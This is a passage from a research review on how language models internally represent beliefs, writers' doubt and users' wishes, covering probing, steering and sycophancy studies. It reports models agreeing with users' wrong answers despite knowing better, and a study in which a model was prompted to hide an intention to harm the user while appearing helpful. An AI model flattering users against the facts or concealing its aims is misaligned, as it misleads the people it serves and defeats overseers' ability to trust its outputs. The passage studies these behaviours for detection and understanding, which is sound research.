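*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four requirements for calling a representation belief-like. The requirements concern whether a model internally marks statements as true or false, so to apply them to a hedge, we need statements about the writer, such as "The writer is unsure whether America is ready".

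| Requirement | What it asks | Test for a writer's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Compare it with how sure the authors said they were before writing |
| Coherence | Related statements get consistent values, however someone phrases them | "The writer is unsure" and "The writer is not certain" should match, and "The writer is certain" should get the opposite value |
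| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | A probe that has trained on op-eds should also work on clinical notes |
| Use | The representation guides the model's output as a belief would | Reversing it should change how the model treats the hedge |

All four are matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none is enough alone. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that identified true statements with high accuracy, using statements without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some of the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned a property that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

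A probe for doubt could fail in the same way. If it has learned to detect hedging words rather than doubt, it will label "There is no perhaps about it" as doubtful. A coherence test would expose that mistake, but it is not enough to identify a belief, because other properties are coherent too. For example, what most Westerners believe may be about as consistent as what is true.

Failing the uniformity test is less serious for an editing model. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it lets researchers decode beliefs about subjects they haven't tested. They cite weak evidence that models fall short of it. The direction that separates true from false statements about cities seems to differ between positive and negated sentences. A model might also encode a columnist's doubt and a doctor's doubt differently. Researchers would then need a separate probe for each,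 but the model could still be tracking both.

Use is the hardest requirement to test for a belief, because what a model writes also depends on its aims. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive. An editing model that believes the writer is unsure will keep "perhaps" if it aims to be faithful and delete it if it favours confidence. Researchers can at least test whether the belief affects how the model edits the hedge by changing the belief and keeping the draft the same.

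### Do models know when they are wrong?

If a model's hidden states marked a rewrite as unfaithful while the model was writing it, that would strongly suggest an override. Early research on factual questions made such hidden knowledge seem likely. Azaria and Mitchell called their paper "The internal state of an LLM knows when it's lying". *Revealing economic facts* (2025) concluded that language models "know more than they say", because a linear model trained on their hidden states often estimated economic statistics better than their written answers did. The linear model had the advantage of learning from a few dozen correct answers. But after learning from other statistics, it could also do better than the written answers on a statistic for which it had no correct answers.

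Later work suggests a different explanation for many of the successes. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave two small models from 2024 more than 12,000 factual sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might answer "Chicago" because it strongly associates Obama with that city. For an obscure person, it might produce a plausible city without any such association.

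To separate these errors, the researchers stopped information about the person from reaching the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. The researchers then trained probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. In LLaMA-3-8B, the best probe had an AUC of 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.69 for associated ones. In Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63.

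Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and only incidentally whether it is right. When they trained LLaMA to decline to answer in cases of unassociated error, it declined in 82 per cent of new cases, but the same training on associated errors worked in only 33 per cent. An AUC of 0.69 is still better than guessing, and completing a fact is very different from editing an essay. But stock phrases are associations too. If a model produces "the benefits outweigh the drawbacks" as readily as it produces "Chicago" after "Obama", its hidden states may be similar whether or not the phrase is faithful to the draft.

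Other recent studies compare probes with stronger baselines and find that hidden states add little. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* combined hidden states with evidence from the models' outputs and found AUC gains of 0.0016 to 0.0596. The confidence intervals for those gains excluded zero, so the hidden states did add some information.

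Much of what probes detect may be the model's confidence. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for the confidence visible in a model's output removed an average of 60.3 per cent of the probe signal across 14 models. The remaining signal could help catch confident errors, but its size depended on the model's architecture and training.

If a model had private knowledge of its errors, its own hidden states should predict them better than another model's do. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage in a standard evaluation. They suspect this is because different models tend to get the same questions right. If so, the evaluation may miss private knowledge, which would show mainly on questions that only one of the models gets right.

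When a text is based on a source document, its unsupported words can be detected as well from evidence outside the model as from the model's activations. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) trained a detector to find unsupported words in summaries and other texts written by six older models. The detector used only the texts, their sources and two outside models, one of which judged whether the source supported each sentence. It reached an AUC of 0.840, while the two activation-based methods that Itkin lists for comparison had published scores of 0.733 and 0.836. This is not strong evidence against hidden knowledge, because those two methods read the activations of a stand-in model, which can't show what the model that made the error had represented.

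Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, examined models' internals during news summarisation. Average hidden states followed similar patterns in faithful and unfaithful summaries, but the models attended less to earlier text in the unfaithful ones. This would be expected if a model had encoded the source but not used it. It is only a hint, though, since the reduced attention could be a symptom of the error rather than its cause, and similar averages don't rule out a difference that a probe could find.

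*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives a reason why hidden knowledge of errors may be hard to find. The model itself determines whether it refuses to answer, so its hidden states must encode the refusal somewhere. But whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model, so the model need not represent correctness at all.

A writer's doubt is more promising to look for in a model's hidden states than correctness, because the evidence for it is in the draft. An editor that reliably kept hedges while rewording everything around them would have to represent the doubt in some form. But the model may never compute whether its finished rewrite is faithful unless someone asks it to compare the two texts. The negative results therefore make it less likely that a model's hidden states mark its rewrite as wrong, but they give little reason to think the model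 failed to represent the writer's doubt.

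## Intentions that are encoded but not acted on

People who share their work may want praise or criticism, and they often describe it in the same words either way. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used such messages to test whether language models represent what a sender wants and whether they act on it. This is nearly a direct test of whether a model can encode a person's meaning and still write something that ignores it, except that the models were replying to the messages rather than rewriting them.

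### One birdhouse, two wishes

Both versions of a message ended the same way, for example with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the opening showed what the sender wanted. One sender was proud of the birdhouse and didn't usually share such things, which calls for recognition. The other asked the model to be blunt about the flaws. Kwon wrote eight openings of each kind and used them with 60 objects to make 120 messages.

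Kwon first tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from 2024. Kwon trained a probe on the hidden state just before the reply, where the immediately preceding text was identical for both wishes, so the probe could succeed only if the model had carried information forward from the opening. The probe was trained on seven pairs of openings and tested on the eighth. At layer 24 of 36 its accuracy was 1.00, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.48, no better than guessing. At layer 6 the probe's accuracy was only 0.74, which suggests that the model infers the wish over several layers.

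The probe might have been detecting instructions, since only the openings that asked for criticism contained one. Kwon therefore rewrote the other openings as requests too, such as a request to just celebrate. Probes on four models still reached at least 0.95, compared with 0.69 for word counts.

In a harder set of messages, the writer did not state the wish. Someone who mentions that the object is a birthday present for their mother probably hopes for appreciation, while someone putting it in a portfolio probably wants scrutiny. Probes on six models recovered these implied wishes with accuracies of 0.87 to 0.95. Word counts predicted them with an accuracy of up to 0.65, partly because the birthday messages sound warmer than the portfolio ones. To check that the probes weren't just detecting warmth, Kwon trained them on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. Accuracy was 0.83 for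 Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the evidence that models infer an unstated wish is weaker than the original accuracies suggest.

Kwon also probed the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probes identified the stated wish with 0.99 accuracy in both, so these models could recognise it before post-training.

### What the models did with the wish

Qwen2.5-3B respected the wish for recognition in only 65 per cent of its replies. In the others it offered feedback nobody had asked for, as in "I'd love to read your short story and provide feedback". Kwon detected these offers with a list of phrases. Three people, including Kwon, judged 60 replies without knowing which condition each came from, and the list matched their majority verdict on 88 per cent of them.

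Such replies are friendly, and some senders would welcome them. Kwon claims only that the replies often fail to follow a wish that the model represents, not that a model should always withhold feedback.

The failure was clear in only three of the six models that Kwon tested in full:

| Model | Wish for recognition honoured by default | Honoured with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
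| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Probes detected the stated wish with perfect accuracy in all six models, so their accuracy can't explain why some models followed it much more often than others. Kwon also probed a larger seventh model, Qwen2.5-32B, without steering it. This model followed the wish 78 per cent of the time and offered unwanted feedback in the rest of its replies. Kwon places it nearer the models that follow the wish. Frontier models are far more capable than any of these.

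The encoded wish, or at least the words that expressed it, influenced even the three failing models' replies in the right direction, but not enough. These models gave feedback on 68 to 80 per cent of the messages that asked for criticism, and on 35 to 43 per cent of those that called for recognition.

### Strengthening the wish

Kwon next used steering to strengthen the encoded wish. A common method is to subtract the average hidden state for one kind of message from the average for the other, and to add the difference to the model's hidden state as it writes. At layer 24, where the probe did best, this method failed and tended to produce more unwanted feedback. At layer 30, a direction taken from a probe's weights raised the share of replies that honoured the wish from 65 to 82 per cent at half strength and to 98 per cent at full strength. Kwon did not test whether the new direction or the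 later layer caused the improvement.

The steering had a serious side effect. When Kwon applied it to messages that asked for blunt criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77 to 7 per cent in one Qwen model and from 80 to 12 per cent in another. The share fell less in Llama-3.1-8B, from 68 to 42 per cent.

According to Kwon, the strengthened wish for recognition overrode the explicit request. If so, the model was acting on a false idea of what the sender wanted. Steering could also have produced the same result by simply suppressing feedback, but Kwon argues against this because the steering direction was nearly at right angles to the one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it (cosines of 0.09 to 0.13).

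That argument is weaker than it looks, because two directions can evidently track the same property and still be nearly at right angles. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Google model about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". They found two directions in its hidden states that each separated real from invented almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them was only 0.11.

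The 98 per cent figure also comes from replies of only 40 tokens. In replies of 100 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B reverted to giving feedback on 17 of 24 messages despite the steering, compared with 3 of 24 in the short replies. Using the learned direction to steer towards criticism instead of recognition changed the number of short replies with feedback by 14 out of 24, but the most effective of 48 random directions of the same strength changed it by 13. However, the improvement also appeared on objects that Kwon had not used to choose the layer and strength, where the figure rose from 70 to 100 per cent.

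### Where in the model the wish gets lost

In Qwen2.5-3B, steering at layer 24 left the share of honoured wishes at 67 per cent, although the probe's accuracy was already perfect at that layer. Steering at layer 28 raised the share to 100 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering also began to work a few layers after the wish became readable, though the starting point was less distinct.

This could mean that the model represents the wish and then drops it somewhere between those layers. But even when models do act on something, they may represent it several layers before steering can change it. Kwon did not run the comparison that would show this, and treats the gap as consistent with a dropped wish, not as proof of one. Kwon also found no single faulty part. Individually disabling the late attention heads, which move information between tokens, did not make the model honour the wish noticeably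 more often.

Two other tests did not support the explanation. In one, senders described a difficulty and implied that they wanted either sympathy or a solution. Probes detected which they wanted with accuracies of 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 for word counts, but random directions changed the replies as much as the learned direction did. In the other, Kwon predicted in advance that models that act on the wish for recognition would encode it more closely in line with the words that open an appreciative reply. Phi-3.5-mini acted on the wish most often but had the lowest alignment of the six models.

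### Does the model "get it"?

Kwon concludes that a model usually understands what the sender meant ("it gets it") and that the question is whether it acts on it. The results with prompts complicate that conclusion. When a system prompt spelled out what the sender wanted, Qwen2.5-3B honoured the wish 93 per cent of the time. When the prompt only told it to "consider what this person is looking for", the rate fell from 65 to 45 per cent.

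A model that had fully understood the wish would already have had what it needed to follow the second prompt. The first prompt supplied the answer, so it is weaker evidence that the model could have used its own. Kwon suggests that Qwen took the second prompt as permission to help. That would point to a strong habit of helping, but it would also mean that Qwen misjudged what the person wanted even while trying to consider the person's wishes.

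### Knowing the rule and sorting by the old one

Children do something similar. Three-year-olds who have been sorting cards by colour often keep doing so after an adult tells them to sort by shape. Yet when asked where the trucks go in the shape game, they answer correctly.

Munakata and McClelland (2003), in *Connectionist models of development*, explain this with simulated neural networks, drawing on an argument from Munakata (2001). Representations vary in strength. A weak representation of the new rule is enough to answer the question, because nothing competes with it there, but it is not strong enough to overcome the habit that earlier sorting has built up in the sorting task.

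Like the question about the trucks, a probe reads the sender's wish with nothing competing against it, and its accuracy does not show how strongly the hidden state encodes that wish. Suppose the hidden state has a value of +*s* when the sender wants recognition and −*s* when they want criticism, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If *s* is 0.3, a probe is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If *s* is ten times larger, the probe is right practically every time, a difference researchers would hardly notice.

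Whether the reply honours the wish also depends on *g*, the weight the model gives the wish when replying, and on *h*, the strength of its habit of offering feedback. The model gives unwanted feedback when

*h* > *g* × *s*

Let *h* be 1. Two very different models would then behave in the same way:

| | Strength of the wish, *s* | Weight, *g* | *g* × *s* | Push needed to honour the wish | Push ÷ *s* |
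|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak understanding | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Weak motivation | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7 | 2.3 |

The first model barely encodes the sender's intention, while the second encodes it clearly but gives it little weight. Steering corrects both, and in each case the added signal has to be about 2.3 times as large as the natural one. A successful steering experiment therefore can't show researchers which of the two models they have.

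Other tasks could distinguish a faint representation from a clear one that has little effect on replies. A faint representation should be unreliable wherever something competes with it, including when the model answers questions about a sender who has also given misleading hints. A clear one could still guide those answers.

In the one comparison of this sort in Kwon's results, Llama-3.1-8B complied with the wish for recognition 57 per cent of the time, but when senders said they only wanted to be heard, it held back advice 88 per cent of the time. Both wishes were easy to read from its hidden states (1.00 and 0.97), so the difference may come from a stronger tendency to offer feedback than to offer solutions. It may also come from the messages, because "I'm not looking for advice" is a much plainer instruction than a remark about being proud.

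Some psychologists deny that such children have only a weak grasp of what they should do. Infants make a related mistake when they see someone move a toy to a new hiding place but still reach towards the old one. *Looking closely at infants*, a commentary on a rival model of this error, argues that what matters is working memory and inhibition, and that adults can also intend one thing and do another. On that view, an infant may know where the toy is but be unable to stop the practised reach. A language model might similarly be poor at suppressing trained habits in general. If so, it would fail with many different habits, not only the one researchers tested.

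It seems best to call a lost meaning a capability failure if its representation is too weak to guide the model in other tasks as well, and an alignment failure if the representation does guide the model in those tasks and is overridden only by a particular trained habit. By that standard, Llama's different treatment of the two wishes is weak evidence of an alignment failure. Qwen2.5-3B's response to the vague prompt could reflect either a strong habit or a poor grasp of the wish. Kwon did not measure the strength of the wish separately from the weight the models give it.

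### Does steering reveal a use or create one?

*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that combining probes with steering gives a stricter test than either alone. If steering along the direction that encodes the intention changes the reply, the rest of the model seems able to use that information. This assumes that steering acts in the same way as the natural signal, which may not be true.

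Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give a convincing case of models using a value they encode. They trained models to write down the state of a puzzle after each move, then altered the internal value of one written state without changing the text. A model that used this value should apply the next move to the altered state, and the models did so 80 per cent of the time in one puzzle and 91 per cent in another. Random edits of the same kind produced that result about 2 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the edit had changed the state the model worked from and not just its answer.

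They next examined a standard form of steering, which made Qwen put verbs into the past tense and made Llama translate English into Spanish. For comparison, they took a run in which the model did the task naturally and copied its hidden states into the chosen layer and every later one. Steering achieved 54 per cent of the effect of copying in Qwen and 82 per cent in Llama. But the steering vectors were much larger than the natural difference between the two runs, by a factor of 77 in Qwen and 26 in Llama. When scaled down to the size of that difference, they achieved less than 2 per cent of the effect. Copying the natural hidden state at the chosen layer alone also did almost nothing. Steering had therefore produced the right words without recreating the state from which the model normally produces them.

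Kwon's steering could have done the same. At full strength, the push was as large as an average hidden state at that layer. Galeone and colleagues used a push only 0.6 per cent as large as their model's hidden states to stop it from adding unwanted formatting marks, although their direction came from the output vocabulary and so acted very directly on the first token. Kwon did not compare the push with the natural difference between the two kinds of message. Without that comparison, the result shows only that a strong push in this direction makes replies more appreciative, not that the wish would have guided them if it had been slightly stronger.

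Researchers could follow up by asking the steered model what the sender wants. If steering changes the encoded wish, the model should answer "recognition" even when the sender asked for criticism. If it still answers "criticism" while replying with praise, steering is probably affecting only the reply.

Failed steering is no easier to interpret. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 400 descriptions of medical cases, and the model flagged only 65 of the 144 hazardous ones. A probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. The most successful steering corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had flagged. Basu and colleagues infer that the model has near-perfect knowledge that current methods can't turn into action.

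The model's knowledge may be less perfect than the probe's result suggests. A physician wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real patient messages. The physician's cases contained 132 of the 144 hazards, so a probe that only recognised which half a case came from would have had an AUC of 0.83. Some of the real probe's success may therefore have come from the style of the cases, which doesn't show whether a patient was in danger.

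The researchers may also have steered in the wrong direction. Galeone and colleagues found that steering along one of their two directions made their model invent more answers about things that don't exist, while steering along the other cut invented answers from about 70 to 40 per cent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that steering produced the intended action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing the whole hidden state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with one from another run produced the intended action in 20.8 per cent. The encoded information therefore had some effect, but a single direction did not capture it.

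### Intentions that a model cannot report

The children could state the rule that they failed to follow. A language model may also carry information about an intention that it can't state when asked. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told a small model, Olmo 3, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then gave short answers to 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives you too much change. Amram removed every answer that revealed the intention.

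Amram did not ask the base version of Olmo about these answers. Instead, Amram measured how probable it found each answer *x* after a description of a secretly harmful assistant, *A*, and after a neutral description, *B*:

score = log *P*(*x* | *A*) − log *P*(*x* | *B*)

A positive score means the answer is more likely to come from the harmful assistant. Added up over 30 answers, the scores separated the two sources with an AUC of 0.94. When Amram asked GPT-4.1 directly which assistant had written each answer, it reached 0.48. The model that had written the answers reached 0.36, worse than guessing.

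A wrong answer to a direct question therefore doesn't prove that a model has no information about an intention. But Amram, not the base model, compared the two probabilities. Like a successful probe, the result shows that the information is available to an outside observer, not that the model understands the intention. Amram also had to guess the intention in advance. A vaguer description, of an assistant with some hidden intention, also picked out answers from a model that had only been told it loved owls.

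These intentions belonged to a model following a prompt, and a human author's intentions may leave quite different traces. An editor also usually has one draft to work from, not thirty. Still, researchers could use the same method on an editing model by comparing the probability it assigns to a draft after "The writer is unsure" and after "The writer is certain". If the model reliably assigned a higher probability after the right description but gave the wrong answer when asked, researchers who relied on its answer would underestimate what it had extracted from the draft.

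### The same experiment on an editor

Researchers do not yet seem to have probed a model for an author's stance, doubt or tone while it edits or summarises. The closest work measures only the texts. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tracks how rewriting changes the certainty of science news and radiology reports, and finds distortion even in rewrites about as long as the original. Shortening therefore can't be the only reason models lose hedges, but these measurements can't show whether the models encoded the hedges.

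Kwon's matched messages would adapt well to this. Two drafts could end with the same paragraph, which says that America is not ready for self-driving cars. Earlier in one draft, the writer admits to changing their mind every week, while in the other they say they have never been surer of anything. Researchers would ask a model to polish each whole draft, probe the model for the writer's doubt just before it writes the final paragraph, and have human readers judge how sure the writer sounds in each polished version.

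If the probe could tell the drafts apart but the readers could not, the researchers could then strengthen the model's encoded doubt by no more than the natural difference between the two drafts. If this small change made the model restore the doubt, the model would have been close to using it already. If only a change many times larger worked, the researchers would still not know whether the model had ever been able to use the doubt.

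## How other signals override what a model has encoded

Researchers have traced two kinds of conflict through the layers of a model. In the first, a form of sycophancy, a user states a wrong answer to a factual question and the model agrees, although it answers correctly when the user doesn't suggest an answer. In the second, a text contradicts something the model learned in training, as happens when an author makes an unusual claim and an editing model "corrects" it. Both are similar to a model dropping an author's "perhaps", which researchers have not yet traced this way.

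In either conflict, the model might work out the right answer and then have a stronger signal outweigh it, which is what people usually imagine when they say a model knew better. Alternatively, the competing signal might come first and prevent the model from working out the right answer.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They asked each question once on its own and once with a sentence in which the user favoured a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". With that sentence added, the models chose the user's answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average.

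To find out when the user's answer took the lead, the researchers used a method called the logit lens. It converts the hidden states of earlier layers into scores for the next token, as if the model had stopped there. The researchers rescaled the scores of the four options at each layer:

score of an option = (its raw score − lowest raw score) / (highest raw score − lowest raw score)

If the raw scores were 9 for the user's answer, 6 for the correct one, and 5 and 3 for the others, the user's answer would score 1 and the correct one 0.5.

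In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, neither answer was clearly ahead in the first ten. The correct answer pulled ahead between about layers 16 and 19 when the user gave no opinion, but the wrong answer pulled ahead when the user gave one. The model's overall predictions in the two runs diverged sharply only in later layers. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in representation. But they measured the deeper change with the logit lens too, so it concerns what the model was about to output rather than everything its hidden states contained.

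They then used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another to test whether it causes a behaviour. Llama's sycophancy fell by 36 per cent when they copied a state from the run without a user's opinion into the run with one. Copying in the other direction made the model sycophantic in 47 per cent of cases where no user had given an opinion.

These results hold in both directions, as a causal explanation requires, but the researchers patched layer 32, the last layer. A model computes its next token directly from that layer, so replacing the state there comes close to replacing the answer. This would be true for almost any behaviour, so the results show little about where the opinion took effect. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that patching results also depend on which prompts researchers compare and how they measure the change.

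Despite the study's title, the correct answer never had a strong lead in Llama when the user had given an opinion. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion prevents a preference for the correct answer from forming. But the logit lens detects an answer only once it is in a form the model could output, so the knowledge might have been present in another form.

### Where the opinion enters

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* located the opinion's effect more precisely by adding a control, in which the researchers swapped the letters of two options so that the correct answer, "helium", moved from D to B. The model's answer changed from D to B, as it would if a user's opinion had swayed it toward B, but here the change was correct. The researchers could then separate the layers that look up an answer from those that respond to an opinion.

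The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the original run into each of the other two, one layer at a time. They measured how much of the original answer this restored:

recovery = (*D* after patching − *D* before patching) / (*D* in the original run − *D* before patching)

*D* is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. If *D* was 4 in the original run and −2 in the run with the opinion, and patching raised it to 1, the recovery would be 3/6, or half.

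In the control, patching Llama-3.1-8B had almost no effect before layer 17, which suggests that the model retrieves its answer from that layer onwards. In the run with the opinion, patching began to help at around layer 12, so the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves any answer.

A small group of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. Probes could recover the user's answer from these heads' output, but little about the correct answer. Among questions where Llama had adopted the user's answer, copying in the output of four of these heads from the original run reduced sycophancy from 100 to 13.5 per cent. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described an answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

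The later attention heads normally retrieve the correct answer, but when a user gives an opinion, they retrieve the user's answer instead. The early heads seem to point to that answer rather than contain it. When the researchers copied the early heads' output into a run on an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as the later heads' output did. A pointer to option B would mean little there, because the options are different.

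This looks more like misdirected retrieval than suppressed knowledge. Llama has the knowledge, because it answers correctly when asked the question alone, but it may never retrieve it once the user has spoken. An editing model could fail similarly if something steered it towards a stock conclusion before it had used the author's. A probe applied just before the new sentence might then fail to detect the author's stance, even though the hidden states for the draft contained it.

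Vague pushback works differently. When the user simply said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same. Several of the others encoded the correct answer Llama had already given and appeared to suppress it. This is closer to an override in the usual sense, and also closer to editing, because the correct answer was already in the conversation, as an author's claim is already in the draft.

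### Do models register the error?

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that sycophantic models detect a user's mistake but agree anyway. Pandey ranked the attention heads of twelve open models twice by how much their output differed between right and wrong answers. The first ranking used prompts in which a user gave an answer and asked, "Am I correct?" The second used prompts that asked whether a statement was true or false. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. The overlap ranged from 40 to 87 per cent across the models.

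When Pandey switched off the shared heads in Gemma, its agreement with false beliefs rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy on the true-or-false questions hardly changed (69 to 70 per cent). The heads evidently help Gemma avoid agreeing with a mistaken user. But if Gemma relied on them to judge what is true, switching them off should also have lowered its accuracy. Either the model has another way to judge truth, or the heads do something more specific than detect errors.

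Qwen3-8B's results are even harder to fit to a single explanation. The model agreed with every false belief in the test, and switching off its shared heads reduced its agreement by 61 percentage points. Heads that seem to help another model resist false beliefs may therefore have the opposite effect in Qwen3-8B. It also scored 50 per cent on the true-or-false questions, no better than guessing, so it is unclear whether it had detected the errors.

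Pandey's best evidence for an override comes from two versions of a larger Llama model with the same pretraining but different post-training. Agreement with false beliefs fell from 39 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Removing the associated direction from the hidden states increased agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and by 27 points in the newer one. The newer post-training seems to have made the model rely more on a signal it already had. If so, the older model failed at least partly because it gave that signal too little weight.

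*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* points out that Pandey found these heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads probably reflect whether an opinion is correct rather than the opinion itself. The two studies may have found two conflicting signals, one in early heads that indicates what the user believes and one in other heads that marks it as false. Neither study tested whether both signals are active in the same reply.

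### Facts and opinions

An author's stance usually can't be marked as false. Pandey also tested contested statements such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". Some of the same heads responded most strongly to these, but the direction they wrote into the hidden states was nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors. Switching the heads off changed agreement only slightly, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. The mechanism for facts therefore doesn't carry over to opinions in a straightforward way, even within one model.

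In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that the relationship between how a model represents giving in on facts and giving in on opinions depends on the model. In their conversations, the assistant first corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. They trained probes on each kind of conversation to distinguish replies that gave in from replies that held firm, then tested each probe on the other kind.

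| Model | Trained and tested on facts | Trained and tested on opinions | Trained on facts, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The figures are AUCs. Gemma seems to represent giving in on a fact and giving in on an opinion similarly, while Llama mostly represents them differently. The steering results were consistent with this: the directions for the two kinds of giving in had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama, and in Llama each direction worked much better on its own kind. But the probes read the hidden state at the end of the finished reply, so they may have detected the reply's content rather than what led the model to produce it.

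Replies that read alike may have different causes. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, proposed three modes of sycophancy. A classifier given only the replies identified the mode 57.8 per cent of the time, but a linear probe on the model's hidden states separated all three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Some of that separation may reflect the situations that produced the replies, since hidden states also carry information about the prompt.

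### When a text contradicts memory

When a model corrects an author's unusual claim, it favors what it learned in training over what the author wrote. In this respect, such a bad edit is the opposite of sycophancy, in which a model defers to the user despite what it learned. A model that always deferred to its users ought to be good at preserving their claims.

Some studies test whether models answer from the text or from memory when the two conflict. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Averaged over six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorised answer only 24 per cent of the time.

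Larger models relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and memorised answers. This is partly because small models had less to remember. Several could not name the author of a single book in the test, so their following the text does not show that they gave it priority over memory. This kind of failure may get worse as models become more capable, because they would have more knowledge that could override what an author wrote.

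Post-training had no consistent effect. It made memorised answers 12.7 points less common in the Qwen3 models but 20.9 points more common in one version of Mistral's Ministral. The wording of the question had a far larger effect. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the usual question with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of", changed the share of memorised answers by 95 points. A model that consistently favoured its memory, or consistently favoured the text, should not be so sensitive to wording.

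When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborated on the false claim, all 31 models became more likely to follow the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two experiments from before 2025 that support this result. In one, which swapped names in a text, models kept the memorised answer 47 per cent of the time. In the other, which used fluent contrary passages, models followed the text 96 per cent of the time. The paper also reports that GPT-5.2, a much newer model, fell from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent accuracy on questions it could otherwise answer when plausible text contradicted what it knew. An unusual claim that an author argues for at length may therefore be safer than one mentioned in passing.

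The logit lens separated the text's answer from the memorised one only in the second half of the networks' layers. Earlier work had identified some attention heads that favoured memory and others that favoured the text. But Fouilhé and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which heads switched roles when the conflict changed slightly, so disabling a "memory head" might not reliably protect an author's claim. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examined conflicts between two memorised facts and traced them to the last few layers. It tentatively suggests that the output follows whichever signal the prompt activates most strongly.

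In these experiments models had to supply facts, whereas an editor has to pass on what the author said, true or not. Summarising famous books is closer to that job. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarise 25 classics, once from memory and once from the full text with an instruction to ignore anything they already knew. When the models compared the summaries for completeness, they usually rated those based on the text higher, but for *Ulysses* they usually rated those from memory higher. Memory can evidently compete with a text the model has been given. But what the models remembered was mostly true of the text too, so the study could not show memory replacing what an author wrote. Rewriting the ending of a famous novel before asking for a summary would test that.

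### Errors that may not need a rival

Many unfaithful summaries seem to result from mishandling the source, with no obvious competing signal. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) studied models from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation, which are now mainly of historical interest. Of 100 unsupported statements taken from the better models' summaries of news articles, 83 misrepresented the article, often by getting a name or an action wrong. Only 17 brought in outside information, and 11 of those came from a single small model.

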